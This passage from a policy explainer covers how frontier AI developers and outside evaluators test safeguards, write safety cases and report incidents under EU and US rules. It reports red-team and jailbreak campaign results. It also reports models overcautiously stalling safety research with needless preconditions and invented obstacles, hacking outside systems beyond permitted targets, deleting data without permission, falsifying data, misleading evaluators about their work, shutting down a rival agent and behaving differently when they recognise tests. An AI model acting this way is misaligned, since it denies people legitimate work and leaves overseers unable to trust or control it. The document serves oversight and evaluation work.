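OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. The first test used a fixed set of difficult prompts, half of them written by an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. The second used attackers that could adapt to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports the second test's results by the number of attempts allowed, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, but the second is much more relevant to the example developer's claim about a week of effort.

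The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to extrapolate to more attempts because the average is consistent with different patterns of vulnerability. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45%. If attacks always succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, the chance would stay at 8.5%. An attacker who could adapt might do better than either estimate.

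*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) also found that fixed attacks make models look safer than they are. The study used four families of automated jailbreak to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models voted on every apparent success, because an attack tool can mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. The models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises of a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models can be broken by sustained automated attacks.

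UK AISI's experience is similar. Davies reports that his team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, though this took increasing effort as defences improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A claim that nobody can defeat a safeguard is therefore unlikely to be true. A developer can more credibly claim that defeating it takes a certain amount of skill and time, and that the developer would probably notice.

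One way to test such a claim is to count whole attack campaigns. The example developer could hire 60 testers with the right background and give each a 40-hour week to try to break the safeguards. Each tester's attempts depend on one another, but the campaigns are independent if the testers don't share notes. If all 60 fail, the developer can be 95% confident that such an attacker's chance of success is below 4.9%, which is barely enough to support its claim. If one succeeds, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%, and the test no longer supports the claim.

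Real attackers share their methods, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. The developer should therefore also run a test in which the testers cooperate, and record how long they take to find a working attack and how quickly staff detect and block it.

Successful jailbreaks also differ in severity. One that produces a single rude answer is much less serious than one that gives access to a whole field of weapons knowledge. Anthropic has noted that there is no agreed way to describe this difference and has proposed one for discussion. Until developers adopt a common scale, two companies that each report "three jailbreaks found" may have problems of very different severity.

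### Margins and retests

The Code requires the safety margin to allow for the model becoming more capable after the tests, but doesn't specify the margin's size. The 60 campaigns leave almost no margin, because their upper limit of 4.9% is just below the 5% in the claim. To show that the chance was below 2%, the developer would need 149 campaigns without a success. That is nearly 6,000 hours of work, or about 37 people working full-time for 20 business days.

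A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting before it is sure a model is dangerous. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber risk level. It tightened security around the model while testing continued, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

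Test results also go out of date. A Signatory must update its Model Report if it has good reason to think its case for release no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools, a serious incident has happened or researchers have found a better way to test. If the Signatory is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months, but it may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

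Even a routine upgrade can weaken a safeguard. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which according to thezvi was a partial fix. A developer that assumed the old version's test results still applied would have missed the problem. Developers can test each new version against every jailbreak found in the past, as OpenAI does. This takes little effort, but it can't reveal a weakness to new attacks.

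Developers can also test safeguards against past incidents. After OpenAI models hacked another AI company in 2026, OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. The result is useful but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew which attack the safeguards had to stop.

### When the model is the threat

Some mitigations are meant to stop the model itself from doing things nobody asked for, such as breaking into a system that blocks its task or lying about its work. They include training, monitoring and clear limits on what the model may do. Testers have to put the model in situations that encourage misconduct and count how often it happens, because they can't hire someone to play the attacker.

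In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested training designed to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The companies warned that part of the fall might have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

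OpenAI also tested Astra on real work, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to its last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model imitated the computer tools' responses, and a monitor scored the results. The monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

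The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. However, the monitor can count only the misconduct it recognises. Even 34 flags in 54,218 tasks would still mean about 630 per million. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks may differ from outside customers'.

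Two other tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a serious attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. UK AISI also used hard hacking exercises, but its simulation appeared to give the model internet access by accident. In that test, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol did in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

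A developer that ran only the first test could have concluded that its alignment training had solved the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that a score of zero on two planted services doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit. OpenAI built the test after the hacking incident and used hacking exercises like those involved, so it was testing for a failure it already knew about.

UK AISI also tested a simple mitigation. In the version OpenAI describes in the system card, the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. This is good evidence that clear instructions help. But with 500 runs, the true rate under the more explicit instructions could still be as high as about 1.3%, and a customer may not write instructions as carefully as the testers did.

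Tests before release can also miss whole types of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed problems that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Closely watched internal use is an important part of the evidence that this kind of mitigation works.

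A bad test result can stop a release. In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and described its own actions inaccurately. It had improved in other respects, so an average across all tests might have hidden these problems.

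### Protecting the weights

Developers need a different kind of proof that model weights are secure. They can't recover stolen weights the way they can fix a filter after a jailbreak, and they can't estimate a theft rate by letting people make thousands of attempts.

The Code therefore starts with a Security Goal, in which the developer specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include insiders, among them AI models that try to exfiltrate their own weights. The Code then lists security measures, such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and limiting who can access them. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

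An inspector can check directly whether most of these measures are in place, but the developer has to attack its own defenses to find out whether they work together. The Code calls for frequent attack exercises, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity and, if the developer lacks the expertise, independent security reviews.

Exercises are informative only if they come close to the Security Goal. Suppose a developer claims to withstand ten people working for three months, which is about 130 person-weeks of effort. An exercise in which three people attack for two weeks uses six person-weeks, less than 5% of that. If the three get in, the claim is false, but their failure would show very little about whether the stronger group would fail too. The developer can make up for some of the difference by giving its testers a head start, such as a stolen employee password, and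 checking whether the remaining defences stop them.

Having no known thefts is also weak evidence, because skilled thieves try to leave no trace. Staging a theft to see whether the security team notices is more informative.

When a model gets more dangerous, its developer may have to raise the Security Goal partway through development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company moved work on Astra to its strictest security level, tested the security boundaries with simulated attacks, and paused any work that did not yet comply. Such a pause delays development, so it is better evidence of commitment than a written policy.

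### The safety case

Once the developer has several kinds of test results, it has to explain why together they show that the risk is acceptable. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence to that conclusion. The Code doesn't use the term, but the justification in a Model Report needs most of the same parts.

For the example model, the main claim is that releasing it through the developer's own service will not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. It could rest on five supporting claims:

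| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice needs sustained, tailored help | Work with biologists on the scenario; transcripts from the study of 100 novices | A route to a weapon that needs only a few answers |
| The service very rarely gives such help | 149 attack campaigns without a success | A published universal jailbreak; a new product with weaker filters |
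| Staff would notice and close a bypass within days | Drills with planted conversations | Attackers who spread their questions over many accounts |
| The model will not evade or disable its own safeguards | Simulated tasks; monitored internal use | Signs that the model behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Attackers within the Security Goal cannot steal the weights | Attack exercises; independent security review | A breach, or interest from a stronger attacker |

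Setting the argument out in a table makes it easier to challenge. A reader can accept the campaign results and still question whether a novice needs sustained help. Doubts about the individual claims also accumulate. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five claims, and its possible errors are unrelated, it should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. Because the claims partly overlap, the main conclusion might still hold if one of them were false, but the developer has to explain why.

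The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to release the model. They may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when they have enough. A tidy structure can also make a guess about attackers look as solid as a measured failure rate. Developers can reduce both problems by deciding before testing which results would block the release, and by asking someone with no stake in the release to argue against it. The Code helps by requiring external evaluators for most new systemic-risk models.

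### Models that recognise tests

Every test of a model's conduct depends on the model behaving as it would in real use, which has become harder to assume. In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest included written reasoning that mentioned being evaluated. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra.

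Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.05%, and the model appears 20 times safer than it is in real use.

The same reasoning applies to o3's covert-action rate, which fell from 13% to 0.4% after training. If recognising tests were the only reason for the fall, the trained model would have had to recognise about 97% of them and behave well in all of those, even if the original model had recognised none. The training therefore probably had some real effect, but these figures don't show how large it was.

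Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack a target it would leave alone in reality. Astra often considered the possibility that UK AISI's environment was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. Such a belief does not fully excuse a model's actions, however, because it can be mistaken. UK AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted targets.

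OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its simulation of staff tasks. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had done so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo drew a stricter conclusion from its own work. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because of the high awareness and because testing lasted only three days. Under the Code, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests.

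More realistic tests help, and so does comparing test results with monitoring data from after release. If misconduct is more common in real use than in the tests, the developer has to revise its safety case.

### Models that quietly do less

Developers increasingly use AI models to write tests, attack safeguards and grade the results. In August 2026, OpenAI found that one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, had been covertly underperforming on safety research. OpenAI's November report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes how Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project to measure sabotage by models was stuck for days until its researchers switched to another model.

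OpenAI then ran a controlled experiment using pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

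Open refusals explained little of the gap. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded refusals, and 4.7 points when it also excluded runs where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. It had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

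OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. The simplest explanation it offered was excessive caution. Safety research often involves tasks that look harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring, and telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. For someone testing safeguards, a model's motive matters less than whether it says it is holding back, because an open refusal at least shows that the test has not been done.

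Suppose the example developer uses an AI model to make the 300 attack attempts described earlier, and the model makes no real effort in 40% of them. The developer then has only 180 genuine attempts, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If the model avoids the most promising attacks, the result could be far more misleading.

Monitoring may not catch the problem. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the original cases, and they caught little of the underperformance when the company instructed Astra to underperform secretly in separate tests. When staff used Astra, its reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures exclude any cases where the decision did not appear in its reasoning.

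The developer can check its AI tester more directly by planting flaws. For example, it could give the tester ten copies of the service, three of which have a known flaw, without saying which ones. Finding all three would make the tester's clean result on the real service more believable, but if it finds only one, the developer should not rely on such results. The developer can also repeat important tests with a different model and with human experts, who are unlikely to hold back for the same reasons.

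## Bringing in outside evaluators and auditors

The example developer has now tested its safeguards and written its argument for releasing the model. Outsiders can check this work in three ways. An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get its help with a biological weapon. A reviewer judges whether the evidence in the developer's risk argument supports the conclusion. An auditor checks whether the company did what its safety framework promised, perhaps by examining timesheets to see whether testers spent the promised 200 hours attacking a filter.

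A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. It can follow a weak framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, or skip half the steps it promised and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

### What the laws require

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but doesn't expressly require outsiders to do it. The European Commission's Code goes further. Under Appendix 3, independent external evaluators must test a Signatory's model for each systemic risk, in addition to the Signatory's own tests. There are two exceptions:

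- **The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risk is already known to be acceptable.** The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, create materially different risk scenarios or have other known differences that could increase the risk.
- **The Signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

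The Signatory explains in its Model Report its choice of evaluator or why an exception applies. After release, it must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-safety exception applies.

California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations, and must state in each transparency report how much they were involved. A developer that used no third parties can comply by saying so, unless it committed in its framework to using them.

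| Rule | Outside tests of the model | Outside review of the risk argument | Outside audit against the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | Not required, though the AI Office receives the argument | Not required; the Signatory reviews its own compliance |
| SB 53 | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Not required |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Not required |

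Unlike these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Congress is also arguing over audit requirements, but that evaluators' access still depends on company policy.

### Arranging the tests

If the example developer starts looking for a biology evaluator on the day training ends, it will get results eight weeks later at the earliest, because the public call and the test take four weeks each. Those eight weeks include no time for negotiating a contract or fixing what the evaluator finds. If the developer opens the call halfway through its eight weeks of training, it can have an evaluator ready when training ends.

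Early testing can miss changes the developer makes to the model afterwards. One compromise is for evaluators to measure dangerous abilities, which is slow, on an early version and then run a shorter test on the final version. A check before release also misses the risks of models that a company already uses internally. For this reason, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over checks on one model at launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted that approach, covering AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month.

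Like the developer's own testers, outside evaluators usually need access to both a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the complete service. If they get only the public service, they cannot tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards worked or because the model knows little biology.

Outside evaluators also need information that testing alone cannot provide. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5's final answers would have had much weaker evidence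 on both points.

Testing a model without its safeguards is risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner built all the tests. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Code requires external evaluators to have suitable information security, but a developer should also check the test environment.

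Developers and evaluators can disagree about logs too. The Code bars Signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission, since a developer could otherwise train its model on the questions. But Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored transcripts. A sensible contract would let the developer keep logs for security investigations but forbid training on them.

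### Who pays and who may publish

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. That incentive would be weaker if a common fund paid the evaluator and someone other than the developer chose it. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

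Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later offered better terms. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits. Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

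| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| 3, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

If a company has the right to approve publication, readers who see only favourable reviews cannot tell whether it suppressed an unfavourable one, even if it has never blocked anything. Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can state that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

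The Code protects publication by independent evaluators who test a model in good faith after its release and follow the Signatory's disclosure policy. The Signatory may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing them would materially increase the systemic risk.

### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The Code's requirement for "adequately qualified" and "independent" evaluators is open to interpretation, so the AI Office is developing a scoring system. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the meeting on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are assessing, the skills to evaluate models, and freedom from the developer's managerial,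 financial or operational influence.

The experts responded positively overall, but some raised concerns. They asked the Office to clarify the scoring and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office's answers are its current views, which it may revise as the field develops.

If the Office simply added the scores for qualification and independence, a company with excellent biologists that earns 70% of its income from one developer could get the same total as a university group that takes no industry money but has never tested a frontier model. Neither would be a good choice. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other.

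Strict minimums could also require more testing than the available evaluators can do. Suppose developers release 30 systemic-risk models a year, and each needs four outside tests, one for each risk the Code names. At 20 business days per test, that is 2,400 working days, or about 11 teams working continuously all year. More teams would be needed in practice, because launches cluster and a team that can test for biological risk may not know how to test for manipulation. The exception for similarly safe models would reduce the demand, but not for the most advanced models, which are the hardest to test.

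A shortage of evaluators would make the Code's other exception, for developers that cannot find one, more important. A developer that wanted to avoid outside tests could search half-heartedly and report that it found nobody. Public scores for evaluators would make this harder, because the AI Office could ask why the developer had not approached those with good scores.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

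Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from all its models, and the August 2026 edition shows what outside review of a risk argument can achieve. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report runs to 186 pages and covers three main threats: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because, in controlled experiments, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

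The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several are about the models' aims. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring, which Anthropic expects would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

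In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

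Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

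Jurkovic and colleagues could hold both views because a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor. They were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a risk is low before reading a report. If the methods would give a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should raise the reader's confidence only to about 84%. If they would give a "low" rating just 10% of the time when the risk is high, it should raise the reader's confidence to about 97%.

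METR agreed that the risk was low because capabilities were limited, so its conclusion can't be carried over to the next model, which will probably be more capable. If good monitoring had kept the risk low, the same monitoring might also protect against the next model. The review came out about three months after the date it assessed, and it doesn't amount to approval of anything Anthropic has trained since that date.

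A review like this can show that competent outsiders found the developer's conclusion plausible, and it can identify which parts of the argument to distrust. Readers of the public report could not have learned about the monitoring weakness on their own, because the report left out the relevant examples. The review cannot certify that the developer's facts are correct, because the reviewers did not run their own tests or inspect the monitoring systems. They also did not audit whether Anthropic followed its framework.

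### More access, but less for readers to check

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The review drew on this work, during which the researchers had access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because crossing a threshold can trigger new safeguards.

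Outsiders struggled to judge the wider finding that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers knew that evidence was missing. But readers still had to trust METR's judgement more than they would have if the data had been public.

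In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy what works, independent scientists can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators were too friendly.

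Her objection applies less to audits of specific promises. An auditor doesn't need a science of loss of control to check whether a company tested a filter for 200 hours or published a changelog on time. But if auditors can check only those promises, companies may concentrate on paperwork, and annual auditors could find full compliance at a company whose models were becoming more dangerous.

### Independence and capacity

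Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Mother Jones also notes a tie to OpenAI, since Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on its board.

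METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came before the two autumn reviews, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But these criticisms don't answer Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic was free to ignore all of METR's objections, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In the EU, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, without the developer's invitation.

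Capacity is a more practical problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If six people each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need more than 14 working years to finish.

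Serious incidents are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. If each of the four known incidents occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Embedded evaluators therefore have to use AI models to search for problems, and should test those models with planted examples, especially if the developer supplied the models.

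A small outside team can still make a company check its own work more carefully. Anthropic staff with full access first made a good-faith search of about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which came to light before METR had reviewed anything.

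Outside access is a security risk, since every extra person with access to an unreleased model or its training methods is another possible source of leaks. Companies can limit this risk with company-owned hardware, supervised rooms and restrictions on copying, as banks and defence contractors do. These measures cost money and make evaluators more dependent on the developer's equipment, but they are better than relying on the developer's word.

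### Evaluators inside the company

On 27 November, the AI Office asked for proposals on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access over an extended period. It will discuss them at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have to internal models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It also asks when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

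Embedding evaluators with a developer conflicts with the Office's own criteria. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices, on its hardware and alongside its staff, sees far more than one who tests the model from outside, but is also more exposed to the operational influence that the scoring system is meant to penalise. The call mentions two possible safeguards, rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Rotation limits friendships but removes people just as they have learned how the company works. Cooling-off periods, which could bar an evaluator from joining the developer soon after assessing it, would make the job less attractive in a field already short of qualified people.

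*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own criteria for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic decides who meets those criteria and how much access they get. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its evaluators should publish the contract terms, including who pays and how either side can end the arrangement, along with what the evaluators asked to see and were refused.

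## Reporting incidents and answering the regulator

After releasing a model, a developer must still monitor how people use it, keep records, report serious incidents to authorities and answer regulators' questions. These duties faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during evaluations.

### Monitoring, records and whistleblowers

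Under the European Commission's Code, a Signatory monitors a model from its release until its retirement. Besides its own data, the Signatory reviews police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It also tells users and companies that build on the model how to report incidents to the Signatory or the AI Office. If the Signatory learns something that undermines its case for release, it updates the Model Report.

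Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years, and descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. The Code explains that evidence about an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer learns what happened. Anthropic found one of its 2026 incidents about seven months after it occurred by searching stored transcripts, which would have been gone if the company deleted them after 90 days.

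Staff may know about an incident that their employer has not reported. The Code treats protection from retaliation and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy as signs of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protection had gaps and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office. The Office launched a whistleblower tool in the summer of 2026, according to the Associated Press. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation. Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

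### What counts as an incident

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

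Hacking is not on this list. The Code does set a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that it does not have to report a break-in that did no serious harm. The argument is weaker if the model took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

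- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

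The amended RAISE Act follows California's approach closely but gives developers much less time.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
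| Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
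| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as much tighter than most European guidance. That is true of the Code's deadlines for cyberattacks and deaths, but the Code allows only two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure.

The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A developer therefore can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

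### One incident, hour by hour

The example model is below the American thresholds. Suppose that in 2027 its developer has trained a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so all three sets of rules apply. The developer's staff use agents running on the new model for internal work.

**Monday, 9:00.** A German hospital group calls the developer. Someone has broken into the hospitals' scheduling system, staff have shut it down, and ambulances are taking emergency patients elsewhere. The attack came from the developer's network, but the attacker could be an employee or an intruder. The developer preserves its logs and starts investigating.

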